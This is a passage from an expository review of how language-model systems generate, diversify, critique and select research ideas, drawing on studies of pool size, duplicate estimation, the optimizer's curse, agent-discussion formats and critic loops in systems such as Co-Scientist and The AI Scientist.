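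Cost also limits the size of the pool. Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, treated product development as a search for the most profitable design, in which every additional test costs money. In the normal model with r = 0.3, the 11th idea adds about 0.014s to the expected quality of the chosen idea, and the 101st adds about 0.001s. Language models write ideas cheaply, so the cost of judging them will often determine when to stop adding more.

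### Repeated ideas and effective pool size

Repeated ideas make a pool's effective size smaller than its number of proposals. The effective size is the number of independent ideas that would give the same expected gain. For example, a pool of 100 proposals has an effective size of 10 if it contains ten independent ideas, each worded in ten ways.

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, estimated how quickly repeats accumulate. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish: catch one, release it, and see how often the same fish comes back. If a process can reach T different ideas and each is equally likely, then n draws produce about

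u(n) = T(1 − exp(−n/T))

distinct ideas. The researchers applied this to 1,368 product and business ideas that students in five courses had proposed independently. With a strict definition of a repeat, between 87% and 96% of the ideas in each course were distinct, and the estimates of T ranged from about 1,100 to 2,700. Dahan and Mendelson assumed that every idea was unique, so Kornish and Ulrich point out that their recommended number of tests is an upper limit.

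A designer can use the same method to decide whether to keep generating ideas. If 95 of the first 100 ideas are distinct, T is about 966 and many remain to be found. If only 65 are distinct, T is about 107, so at most around 40 new ideas remain.

Si and colleagues generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Extrapolating the student figures to 4,000 ideas gives between 1,100 and 2,100 distinct ones, so the model's supply seems much smaller, although the two teams defined repeats differently and the model could see its earlier titles. Because e(n) grows so slowly, falling only from 3.62 for 4,000 ideas to 2.75 for 200, losing 95% of the pool to repetition reduces the gain by only about a quarter.

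Ideas can also be related without being copies. Suppose 100 proposals all involve training on conversations, and half of the variance in their quality comes from whether that approach works. The judge can use only the remaining differences to choose between them, which reduces the usable spread to 0.71s. If r is unchanged among these proposals, choosing from the pool helps about as much as choosing from 16 independent ideas.

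Duplicate ideas can also distort the choice, because an idea that appears fifty times has fifty chances of a lucky score. Merging the copies and averaging their scores avoids this, and makes the score more reliable if the scoring errors differ from copy to copy.

Kornish and Ulrich found no evidence that ideas with fewer similar ideas in the pool got higher ratings. In five of their ten tests, ideas in larger clusters had a small advantage, perhaps because many people notice a common need. This may not hold for research, where a popular idea is more likely to have been published already. In the formula, at least, variety helps because it gives the judge more separate chances to find a good idea, not because unusual ideas are better.

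### When early critique is better

Suppose a critique-revision loop improves the average idea by d but reduces the spread from s to s′. If the judge then chooses from the same number of revised ideas with the same r, the expected quality is m + d + r s′ e(n). Deferring critique is better when

r e(n)(s − s′) > d.

With r = 0.3, 100 ideas and a loop that halves the spread, critique should come early if it improves the average idea by more than about 0.38s. This threshold falls to 0.23s with only 10 ideas, and rises to 0.75s with 100 ideas and r = 0.6. Deferring critique therefore requires both a wide pool and a reliable judge at the end. A team with a poor judge should probably accept any improvement in the average that early critique offers.

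The assumption of equal r favors early critique. If the judge's errors stay the same size while the ideas become more alike, the errors obscure more of the differences between ideas. Halving the spread then lowers r from 0.3 to about 0.16, which raises the threshold from 0.38s to 0.56s. Arbuzov notes a similar pattern in peer review, where reviewers can agree less about a pool that earlier selection has narrowed.

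Equal numbers of raw and revised ideas are also unlikely, because critique and revision take extra model calls. If the same budget produces 100 raw ideas or 20 revised ones, and r is 0.3 for both, the threshold is 0.47s. The comparison changes again if judging takes most of the budget, since the judge has fewer revised ideas to read.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the spread shrinks evenly on both sides. Critique could narrow a pool by repairing its worst ideas and leaving its best ones alone, so the judge would lose nothing. It could also turn every unfamiliar proposal into a familiar one, which would remove the ideas that deferral is supposed to protect. Both pools could have the same s′, so an experiment on early critique should compare the best ideas as well as the average and the spread.

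A model may also need revision to reach some good ideas. For example, it might almost never propose, in one attempt, a sycophancy experiment that controls for the assistant learning to contradict everyone, but add that control after an objection. Sampling more first drafts is then a poor substitute for critique. This critique can still come after selection. A system could generate 100 ideas, choose a few and revise those, which keeps the wide pool and improves the finalists. But the judge might reject an idea whose flaws were easy to repair.

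### When quality is skewed

The value of research projects may not follow a normal distribution, since a few can be worth far more than all the others. Girotra and colleagues use a family of distributions in which a parameter ξ sets the weight of the upper tail. For a perfect judge and positive ξ, the gain from choosing the best of n ideas is proportional to n^ξ − 1. With ξ = 0.25, going from 10 ideas to 100 multiplies the gain by 2.8, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution. A long upper tail strengthens the case for a large pool if the judge can recognise the exceptional ideas.

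When a pool has a long lower tail, a judge can get a respectable r by spotting the terrible ideas and still be unable to rank the good ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and measured the effect of each rewrite. A few rewrites were catastrophic, and where such extreme effects occurred, the normal model overestimated how much of the top candidate's measured advantage was real. For research ideas, testing a judge on the better half of a pool would be safer than relying on one correlation for the whole pool.

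### Why the winning score is too high

The chosen idea's score is usually too high, even when the judge doesn't overrate ideas in general. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It happens because picking the highest score favors ideas the judge overrated as well as ideas that are good.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that even unbiased scores can overstate the chosen idea's quality on average. The proof compares A, the idea with the highest score, with B, the idea with the highest true quality. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's quality is no higher than B's, so A's score must exceed A's quality by at least as much as B's score exceeds B's quality. B is the best idea whatever the judge thinks, so its overstatement averages zero when the scores are unbiased. A's average overstatement therefore can't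 be below zero, and it is positive whenever scoring errors sometimes change which idea is chosen.

Suppose scores are unbiased, with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation r between score and quality is 0.3. On average, only r², or 9%, of an idea's lead over the mean score reflects higher quality. The best-scoring of 10 ideas then has an expected score of 6.54 and an expected quality of 5.14, while the best-scoring of 100 has 7.51 and 5.23. The larger pool gives a slightly better idea, but the overstatement grows from 1.40 points to 2.28 because the judge has more chances to make a large error in some idea's favour.

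Real differences between ideas reduce the effect. For three equally good options, the expected overstatement is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the judge's errors. If the options' true values are one such standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54 times that standard deviation, according to a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler. Their original paper gave 0.22.

The usual remedy is to move each score toward the average in proportion to its unreliability. In the example, a score of 7.51 becomes 5.23. The ranking stays the same if all the scores are equally reliable, but the laboratory can better judge whether the winner is worth its cost. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions for this adjustment. For research proposals, that would require records of how earlier projects turned out.

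In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) analyzed 5,610 decisions about transport projects and attributed only about 24% of the $2.77 billion in cost overruns to systematic bias in the estimates. They attributed the rest to choosing the options that looked best. So a drop in the ratings of selected research ideas after execution doesn't by itself show that the original judge was biased.

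Early judging is also subject to the curse, because a loop that keeps whichever version scores higher selects at every step. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, loops that reused 16 test questions ended with scores 13 to 20 percentage points above their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the measured improvement, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

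## Experiments on model agents that generate ideas independently

The experiments on people don't show what makes a pool of ideas from language models varied. Chen and colleagues had model agents follow the procedures used with people, including the nominal group technique.

The study used 20 topics from the subject list of a machine-learning conference, such as reinforcement learning, causal reasoning, and fairness, safety and privacy. In a typical setting, three agents running on DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for four rounds. In the fifth, one of them wrote a research proposal with a hypothesis, a method and an experiment plan. With 50 discussions per topic, each setting produced 1,000 proposals, and the study covers more than 10,000 in total.

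### Blind writing before a discussion

In the open arrangement, the agents speak in turn and each one sees the full conversation. In the nominal-group arrangement, every agent first writes without seeing the others' work. The agents other than the leader then read everything and discuss it for two rounds. The leader joins in the fourth round, and the proposal follows in the fifth. This version omits the private vote that ends the human procedure.

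In the subgroup arrangement, agents change partners every round. Each agent's prompt contains every message from the subgroups it has belonged to and none from other subgroups. The leader typically reads only the last two rounds, so an early idea reaches the proposal only if an agent repeats it.

Blind writing started with the most varied contributions, as expected when agents have nothing to copy. Subgroups became more varied midway through the discussion and had the largest share of critical messages in its second half. GPT-4o mini scored each message from 1 to 10 for how far it disagreed with or departed from the previous one, and messages scoring 7 or more counted as critical. An agent that changes the subject can also score highly, so the subgroups may not have argued as much as the result suggests.

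The early advantage of blind writing did not last into the final proposals. When the agents had senior-researcher personas, the average Vendi Score (the effective number of distinct ideas) within a topic was 3.13 after open discussion and 2.67 after the nominal-group procedure, and it was lower after the nominal-group procedure on all 20 topics. For the topic of fairness, safety and privacy, the score was 2.83 after open discussion and 2.15 after the nominal-group procedure, the lowest nominal-group score of any topic. When the agents had the personas of first-year doctoral students, the scores did not differ significantly (2.24 after open discussion and 2.20 after the nominal-group procedure). Chen and colleagues conclude that designs which preserve independence consistently yield higher diversity, but this comparison, their most controlled one, is evidence against that conclusion.

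Results were mixed in a test with GPT-5.1, whose proposals scored 1.66 after what the researchers call a standard discussion, 2.53 after the nominal-group procedure and 2.82 after the open arrangement described above, which they call recursive. They describe both the standard and recursive versions as sequential conversations and explain little about how the two differ, so it is hard to tell why blind writing did much better than the standard version and somewhat worse than the recursive one.

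One possible explanation for the lower scores is that copying within a discussion can increase variety between discussions. Suppose a final proposal were simply the average of three contributions, each with variance σ², and that contributions to the same discussion had correlation ρ. The variance between final proposals would then be

σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3.

Blind drafts have ρ = 0, so the average of three has variance σ²/3. If later speakers follow the first closely enough to make ρ = 0.5, the variance doubles. Proposals aren't averages, but something similar could happen to them. Three separate drafts may pull the proposal back towards the model's usual answer, while in an open discussion the whole group can follow an odd opening remark. This doesn't explain why the student personas were unaffected. The nominal-group version also keeps the leader out of two rounds, which could matter.

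Each discussion also merged its three drafts into one proposal, whereas experimenters keep every idea from a human nominal group. A system that needs a wide pool of ideas could keep all 150 blind drafts on a topic and show them to a judge without merging them first.

### The personas of the agents

Chen and colleagues also compared five kinds of group, using DeepSeek-V3 throughout. Each Vendi Score in this table covers the proposals from all 20 topics together. DeepSeek-V3 gave the other scores, out of 10, to a sample of 60 proposals from each kind of group.

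| Group | Vendi Score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three first-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| A senior, a mid-career and a first-year researcher | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Three senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| An AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

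The students' proposals were the most varied but had the lowest average novelty, while the interdisciplinary experts' proposals were the least varied and had the highest. Choosing a group by novelty score alone would therefore favor the one whose proposals were most alike. The students' proposals also scored highest on workability, so their variety doesn't seem to come from impractical ideas. But the same model wrote and judged the proposals, and the overall scores of the top and bottom groups differ by only 0.62 points.

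The prompts explain some of these differences. The final prompt for the interdisciplinary group requires a new method that combines principles from biology and medicine, whatever the topic, and "clinical" and "biological" were among the ten most common words in that group's titles. The students' prompt limits the writer to a beginner's level, and the judge found the students' proposals less novel. Pooling the topics widens the gap between the groups, because proposals about robotics and about causal reasoning become more alike if both turn into medical projects. Within topics the gap is smaller, at 2.76 for the students and 2.20 for the interdisciplinary experts.

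Giving agents junior personas doesn't seem to be what widens the pool of ideas. When Chen and colleagues varied only the personas and the tone of the instructions in a conversation without a leader, senior personas scored slightly higher than junior ones within topics (3.02 compared with 2.89). They attribute the narrower pool to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. The leader's prompt supports this reading, since it includes an instruction to assign each collaborator a part of the topic. A collaborator opened a message with a deferential phrase such as "building on" in about 61% of these discussions, and with an objection in fewer than 1%. Deference narrows the pool only if leaders set a similar agenda each time, which is likely when the same model with the same prompt plays every leader.

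The senior group without a leader scored 0.6 to 0.8 higher on within-topic diversity than the leader-led group at all three sampling temperatures tested (temperature controls how random each word choice is). However, the newer runs at 0.3 and 1.0 both scored 0.3 to 0.5 higher than the earlier runs at 0.7. Temperature alone is unlikely to cause that pattern, so something else may have changed between batches. Another comparison in the paper also implies a score of about 1.66 for the senior group, compared with 3.09 here. The exact ranking of the five groups is therefore doubtful, but the evidence that a dominant leader reduces diversity looks fairly good.

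### Larger groups and other models

Chen and colleagues found that increasing groups from three agents to seven raised the diversity of 50 final proposals by only about 7%, from a Vendi Score of 3.09 to 3.32. They also report that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but this drop comes from dividing the score by the number of agents in each discussion. The ratio would have fallen to 0.44 even if the score had stayed at 3.09. The model calls used by the four extra agents would probably do more good in additional discussions.

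The paper also suggests that extra structure hurts o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, because subgroups made its proposals less varied, and that GPT-5.1 stays in a narrow region under every arrangement. Neither claim is secure, because the models had different personas in that comparison. The DeepSeek-V3 agents were senior researchers, the o1-mini agents were students and the GPT-5.1 agents were interdisciplinary experts, so the personas could account for differences between the models. The rise in GPT-5.1's score from 1.66 to 2.82 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it is always narrow. With student personas in a standard discussion, it scored 2.87, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.

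### Planned directions and requests to stand out

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, tested ways to make a pool of ideas more varied without discussion. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for eight-sentence stories, slogans of up to six words, and unusual uses for objects such as a key or a tyre. None of these is a research task. They collected 150 answers for each combination of model, task and method, about 65,000 in all.

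The simplest method runs the same prompt 150 times. A second method starts with one planning call, in which the model names five broad directions that differ in content and leave room for many answers, then makes 30 separate calls for each direction. The remaining methods first generate a complete pool of answers, then make a new set of calls. Each new prompt includes some answers from the pool and requests a new one.

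The researchers tried each method with and without an added request to "stand out from other responses that might be generated for this same task". In the first two methods, the model can't see those other responses, so it has to guess what they would be. The table gives the mean pairwise distance between answers, averaged over models, tasks and samples of different sizes from each pool.

| What each call receives | Without the request | With the request |
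|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| The task and one of five planned directions | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| One earlier answer, different for each call | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Two earlier answers, shared by a pair of calls | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Three earlier answers, shared by a trio of calls | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| The same three earlier answers for all 150 calls | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The request alone made the pool more varied for all three models and used about 1.1 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as the plain prompt. Planned directions increased variety much more. For GPT-5.4, combining the directions with the request increased variety as much as showing each call three earlier answers, but used 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain prompt instead of 3.7 times. The plan adds few tokens because 150 calls share it, while the other methods generate a first pool and then replace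 it.

A request to be different doesn't specify an alternative, so many calls may avoid the most obvious answer but give the second most obvious one. Directions lead them to different answers. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since all 150 calls avoid the same three answers and can end up choosing the same alternatives.

To see how quickly variety accumulates, the researchers grouped the answers to each task into 12 or 15 regions of meaning and drew random samples from each pool. With both planned directions and the request, about seven answers on average were spread across the regions as widely and evenly as all 150 from the plain prompt. With the request alone, it took about 18 answers, and in roughly a fifth of the trials the answers never matched that spread.

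Calls assigned to the same planned direction may still write near-copies because they can't see each other's answers. Showing earlier answers did better than planning directions at keeping each answer distinct from the answer most similar to it. For sycophancy, a plan might separate training data, reward signals, prompts, the model's internal activations and methods of measurement, but all 30 calls on training data could still propose conversations in which the user is wrong. A designer could reduce this repetition by showing each call the titles already written under its direction, though this would be somewhat slower.

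Automatic quality scores stayed steady or improved, but the main score for slogans is partly circular. It rewards phrases that other slogans don't use, so a more varied pool tends to score higher. When the researchers excluded slogans, the request to stand out still raised quality with every method, but planned directions without the request no longer reliably did. No human expert rated the answers. Research proposals also have to satisfy many more constraints than slogans, and some of a model's five directions might contain no workable project.

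### When reading other ideas helps

Reading earlier answers made the pool more varied in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, but following a leader seemed to make it less varied in Chen and colleagues' study. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for a new answer, while Chen and colleagues told the agent writing the final proposal to build on at least three or four points from the discussion.

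Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, found that one agent that could see its own earlier ideas produced more varied ideas than parallel agents with identical prompts. The parallel agents' ideas often overlapped because none of the agents could see what the others had written. Asking one agent for several ideas in a single response produced the most diversity. These results are a problem for anyone who wants to copy the human nominal group exactly, because isolation prevents imitation but also prevents a model from detecting that it is repeating itself.

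Discussion could still improve individual ideas. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compares 4,541 ideas from teams of agents with 341 from human teams on six problems, and reports that the agent teams were more creative than both the human teams and single agents. Creativity here is a property of each idea, so the agent teams' ideas could still be less varied as a group. The agent teams did better when their conversations ranged widely, which suggests that discussion prompts should encourage agents to change direction as well as refine ideas.

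### Why separate runs are not separate minds

Separate runs of one model are statistically independent, but they draw from the same distribution of answers. An idea that appears in 1% of runs will probably be missing from a pool of 50, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300 runs.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, used similar tasks to compare repeated model runs with answers from people who had no AI help. They divided the mean pairwise distance among a model's answers by the distance among the human ones, so a ratio of 1 means equal variety. The ratio was below 1 for all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, including 0.18 for GPT-5.4's slogans and 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggested uses for objects. Giving the models 32 different personality profiles raised the ratio in eight of the nine cases,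 to about 0.93 for GPT-5.4's slogans.

The gap depends heavily on the measure. When Azad and Baten instead counted how often two object uses expressed the same underlying idea, the ratios were between 0.72 and 0.94. Models may therefore repeat their style and wording more than their ideas, but they still repeated ideas more often than people did.

Researchers similarly disagree about whether different models share habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models each answered an open-ended prompt 50 times, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own style and ideas, those 50 answers would all have come from one model. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same prompt resemble each other even when they express different ideas. Between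 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a cosine similarity above 0.8, the threshold used in the original study. Pairs in that study exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity.

This objection also applies to the duplicate counts for research ideas, because Si and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.8, as did Ueda and colleagues. The error rate will vary with the embedding model and the kind of text, but some ideas they removed as duplicates may have been distinct. The true share of distinct ideas in the pool of 4,000 could therefore be higher than the reported 5%.

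Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 models write metaphors about time, and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared it to a river, although the models came from three companies. Many other comparisons appeared occasionally, so the models could produce alternatives. That is encouraging for methods that change the prompt, since they only have to make these alternatives more common.

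Mixing models seems to increase diversity despite the habits they share. Chen and colleagues formed student groups from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the average Vendi Score within topics rose from 2.76 to 3.40, with increases on 19 of the 20 topics. A smaller test on five topics found no gain for students, but it used half as many discussions per topic, which tends to lower the score. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* also reports that pooling product ideas from different companies' models increased diversity. In that study, several techniques, including random personas or design constraints and asking the model to reason in steps, brought diversity almost to the human level.

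These experiments can identify causes of diversity because they change the prompt, the group or the flow of information and then measure how diverse the resulting ideas are. They don't show whether any proposal is correct, since nobody carried the proposals out. Agreement between runs of one model doesn't establish that a proposal is correct either. If 40 of 50 separate runs propose that sycophancy comes mainly from users' ratings of answers, they may all be repeating an explanation that was common in the model's training data. A laboratory should treat these 40 proposals as one hypothesis to test rather than as 40 independent pieces of evidence for it.

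## Experiments and working systems that put a critic in the loop

Keeping model runs separate stops them from copying each other, but it also leaves flaws in their ideas unchallenged. Ueda and colleagues measured how adding a critic changes a pool of research ideas. They tested ten configurations on each of the seven topics used by Si and colleagues, which include bias, factuality and safety in language models. GPT-4o-mini generated five ideas per run, with 20 runs of each configuration per topic, for a total of 7,000 ideas.

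In each run, the model read ten papers drawn at random from a collection on the topic and wrote five ideas, each with a method and an experiment plan. A critic then read the five ideas together and returned up to five criticisms, quoting the sentence each one addressed. A reviser rewrote the ideas in response. In the baseline, a single model proposed, critiqued and revised the ideas once. Other configurations repeated the cycle up to four times, collected comments from up to four critics before one revision, or gave a specialist persona either to the critic or to the proposer and reviser.

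To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the baseline's proposals with those from each of the other configurations, then ranked the proposals by accumulated score. A configuration as good as the baseline would produce about half of the top-ranked proposals.

| Configuration | Share of non-duplicates | Share of top 10 places | Share of top 20 | Share of top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 0.69 | – | – | – |
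| One self-critique (baseline) | 0.77 | – | – | – |
| Two critics at once | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Three critics at once | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Four critics at once | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Two rounds | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Three rounds | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Four rounds | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Specialist critic | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Specialist proposer and reviser | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

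Criticism left more distinct ideas in the pool, and repeated rounds left more still, but judged quality hardly changed. Adding critics never raised a configuration above the baseline, and only the specialist critic beat the baseline in all three quality columns. Its 55% share of the top ten places across seven topics is 38 or 39 places out of 70, compared with 35 for an even split, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

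### Feasibility, quality and cost in the same experiment

Ueda and colleagues conclude that more varied critics make the final proposals more feasible, but they report no feasibility scores. They mention a rubric for originality, feasibility and clarity when describing the pipeline, but their results contain only the share of non-duplicates and GPT-4's overall preferences. GPT-4 may have preferred the specialist critic's proposals for a reason other than feasibility.

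An effect on feasibility is still plausible because the critic had to check whether a student could finish the project within two months and whether the proposal lacked datasets, metrics, example prompts or test cases. The prompt also discouraged experiments with human participants. For a sycophancy proposal, such a critic would ask which false beliefs the simulated user should state and how to count the times the model gives in. The critic had no instruction to check whether somebody had already published the method.

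The biggest gap is that GPT-4 never compared the uncriticised ideas with the others, so the experiment can't show whether criticism improved judged quality. It shows only that more criticism after the first round made little difference. Ueda and colleagues also recommend three critics with two or three rounds of revision, a combination they didn't test. They acknowledge that the study relied on one model as judge and that no human rated the ideas.

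The comparison also ignores the number of model calls. A run without criticism takes one call, a self-critique takes three, and four rounds take nine. The four-round loop therefore used 180 calls per topic to produce 86 distinct ideas, while the plain prompt used 20 calls to produce 69. Kornish and Ulrich's formula for repeated ideas gives a rough estimate of what the plain prompt could have done with 180 calls. If 69 of the first 100 ideas are distinct, the model can produce about 126 different ideas on a topic, and the 900 ideas from 180 calls would include nearly all of them. By this estimate, the plain prompt would have produced more distinct ideas than the four-round loop with the same number of calls.

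That advantage might not last in a larger search. By the same formula, the four-round loop could reach about 320 different ideas, so it would overtake the plain prompt after roughly 290 calls per topic. Both estimates assume that all ideas are equally likely and all calls equally expensive, which is only roughly true. The extra variety also does little for a laboratory that wants one good project. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with true quality, choosing from 86 distinct ideas instead of 69 improves the expected quality of the chosen idea by about 0.02 standard deviations.

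### Why criticism can widen a pool while discussion narrows it

The increase from 0.69 to 0.86 does not necessarily contradict evidence that interaction between agents narrows the pool of ideas, because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues took one final proposal from each discussion and compared several kinds of discussion. Ueda and colleagues counted all five ideas from every run and compared them with first drafts written without discussion. Neither study directly compared criticism with discussion.

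In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for scientific ideas and three kinds of creative task. They ran each method 15 times per prompt with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and calculated Vendi Scores for groups of five final answers. A much larger Qwen model rated quality. The table shows the results for scientific ideas.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: Vendi Score | Qwen3-8B: quality | Gemma-3-12B: Vendi Score | Gemma-3-12B: quality |
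|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 2.54 | 66.5 | 2.69 | 75.3 |
| Self-critique and revision | 2.59 | 69.7 | 2.72 | 81.8 |
| Five separate answers, from which the model picks one | 2.58 | 67.2 | 2.66 | 76.3 |
| Five agents read each other's answers and revise | 2.47 | 74.0 | 2.44 | 82.5 |
| The same, with a different expert persona for each agent | 2.58 | 72.2 | 2.70 | 81.9 |
| Different styles of thinking, and each agent reads only the two answers least like its own | 3.04 | 71.5 | 3.51 | 82.2 |

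Self-critique improved quality and left variety roughly unchanged. When agents read each other's answers, quality improved further but variety fell, slightly for Qwen and more clearly for Gemma. The final selection can't explain the fall, because picking one of five separate answers hardly changed variety. The fall therefore seems to come from agents reading each other's answers. Copies of the same model can merge their proposals in a discussion, and they probably tend to reach the same compromise in every session. A reviser that receives only objections has no other proposal to merge with its own.

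*Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. A single agent did better on diversity and novelty, while a group of agents did better on quality. But the single agent's results declined over successive iterations, while the group's improved.

If self-critique does not change the variety of ideas, the large increase that Ueda and colleagues found may come partly from differences in wording. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, self-critique raised a measure of wording differences from 69 to 76 for Qwen and from 69 to 73 for Gemma, but the Vendi Scores barely changed. The reviser in Ueda and colleagues' study had to add datasets, metrics and example prompts, and such details can push two versions of one idea below the 0.8 similarity threshold. For example, two short drafts about devil's-advocate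 prompting might count as duplicates until one specifies medical questions and the other political ones.

Some of the increase was probably real, since the reviser could replace an infeasible idea with a new one and, because it worked on five ideas at a time, could make them less alike. Revision could in principle make the ideas within each run more varied while making the runs more similar to each other. If every run ended with the same five ideas, each would look varied, but the pool of 100 would contain only five distinct ideas. A designer who inspects a single session would miss this, but Ueda and colleagues would have noticed it, because they removed duplicates across all 20 runs and only 200 of the 4,950 possible pairs came from the same run.

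Nguyen and colleagues argue that variety within a session is necessary for variety between sessions, which is too strong as a general claim. If the agents in each session all adopted one randomly chosen first draft, they would end with no variety among themselves, but the sessions would differ as much as independent drafts do. Variety between sessions depends on whether different sessions converge on the same answer.

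The method in the last row of the table still increased variety for both models, partly because of which answers the agents read. When agents using Qwen read the two answers most like their own, the Vendi Score was 2.75. It rose to 2.88 when they read two random answers and to 3.04 when they read the two least similar ones. The method's quality score for Qwen was 2.5 points lower than ordinary debate's, but the same method scored about a point higher in this comparison of which answers agents read than in the main results, so small quality gaps here mean little.

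### Where working systems place the critic

Google's AI co-scientist uses criticism at almost every stage. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents built on the Gemini model:

1. A scientist describes a research goal, and the system turns it into a plan with criteria for judging hypotheses.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. One of its strategies is to simulate a debate among experts, so some hypotheses have already faced criticism before another agent reads them.
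3. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick review without web search discards hypotheses that look flawed or unoriginal. The rest get a full review with a literature search, and the agent can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check them one by one.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives them Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points. The leading hypotheses meet in simulated debates, while weaker ones get a shorter comparison.
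5. An evolution agent writes new hypotheses by repairing, combining or simplifying the leading ones, or by deliberately moving away from existing ones.
6. A meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep recurring and adds the summary to the other agents' prompts.

These steps overlap. A supervisor agent keeps assigning work until it decides to stop. The scientist then receives a ranked list and an overview of possible research directions.

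The co-scientist separates generation from critique by role but not in time. The separation of information is also incomplete, because the generation agent receives a meta-review of what earlier reviewers disliked. This may prevent repeated mistakes, but it could also discourage unusual hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues have the generation agent use the feedback selectively so that it doesn't adapt too closely to the reviews. The evolution agent also keeps the original hypotheses and enters each new version in the tournament, so a bad revision can't erase a good idea, as it could in a loop that overwrites its drafts.

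In The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model generates ideas one at a time and criticises each as it goes. It reads an archive of its earlier ideas, which can include review scores from finished projects, and proposes something new. It then scores the idea for interest, novelty and feasibility and revises it over several rounds of self-reflection. The system searches the literature only after generating the ideas, and discards any that are too close to published work.

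A literature search run after an idea is formed can reject the idea but can't help the model find a better one. The second version of the AI Scientist, released in 2025, lets the model search the literature while it is still forming ideas. The developers evaluated both versions mainly by the papers the systems produced, so the evaluations can't isolate the effect of the search's timing. Ding and colleagues found that only nine of 24 research systems reported any method for checking novelty. The rest either lack one or don't disclose it.

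The co-scientist and the AI Scientist use general-purpose models as critics, while *Deep Ideation* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains one to judge research proposals. Its keyword network, built from 107,443 papers at major AI conferences, links any two keywords that appear in the same paper. The generator starts with a keyword, adds linked ones and writes a new proposal after each addition. The critic is a Qwen model fine-tuned on 4,278 examples based on public peer reviews. It scores every proposal from 1 to 5 for novelty and feasibility and explains the scores.

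The generator reads these scores and explanations, along with all earlier proposals, before its next step. If novelty is low, its prompt suggests choosing keywords further away in the network, and if feasibility is low, it suggests closer ones. When the set of keywords is full, another model call decides whether to replace a keyword or rewrite the proposal. Criticism therefore affects the direction of the search as well as the wording of a proposal. The training gives the critic information that the generator may lack, but it could also teach the critic to reproduce past reviewers' dislike of unfamiliar work.

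A few systems briefly delay criticism. In *TianJi* (2026), a system for atmospheric science, several researcher agents read abstracts and propose hypotheses in a first round without debate. They debate in later rounds, and a host agent scores the hypotheses after each round. This resembles the opening of the nominal group technique, but critique and revision begin as soon as each agent has made a proposal.

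### What happens without the critic

Designers can test a component's value with an ablation, which means removing it and measuring how much performance drops. Gottweis and colleagues report ablations for every type of specialised agent in the co-scientist, but most compare two versions of the same agent, and none removes the reflection agent or delays its reviews until generation is over.

In one of these comparisons, the researchers gave the reflection agent ideas from recently published biology papers, which were no longer new. It gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. The co-scientist's quick first review runs without search, so it probably lets many old ideas through. The test contained no new ideas, so it can't show how often this review rejects new ideas.

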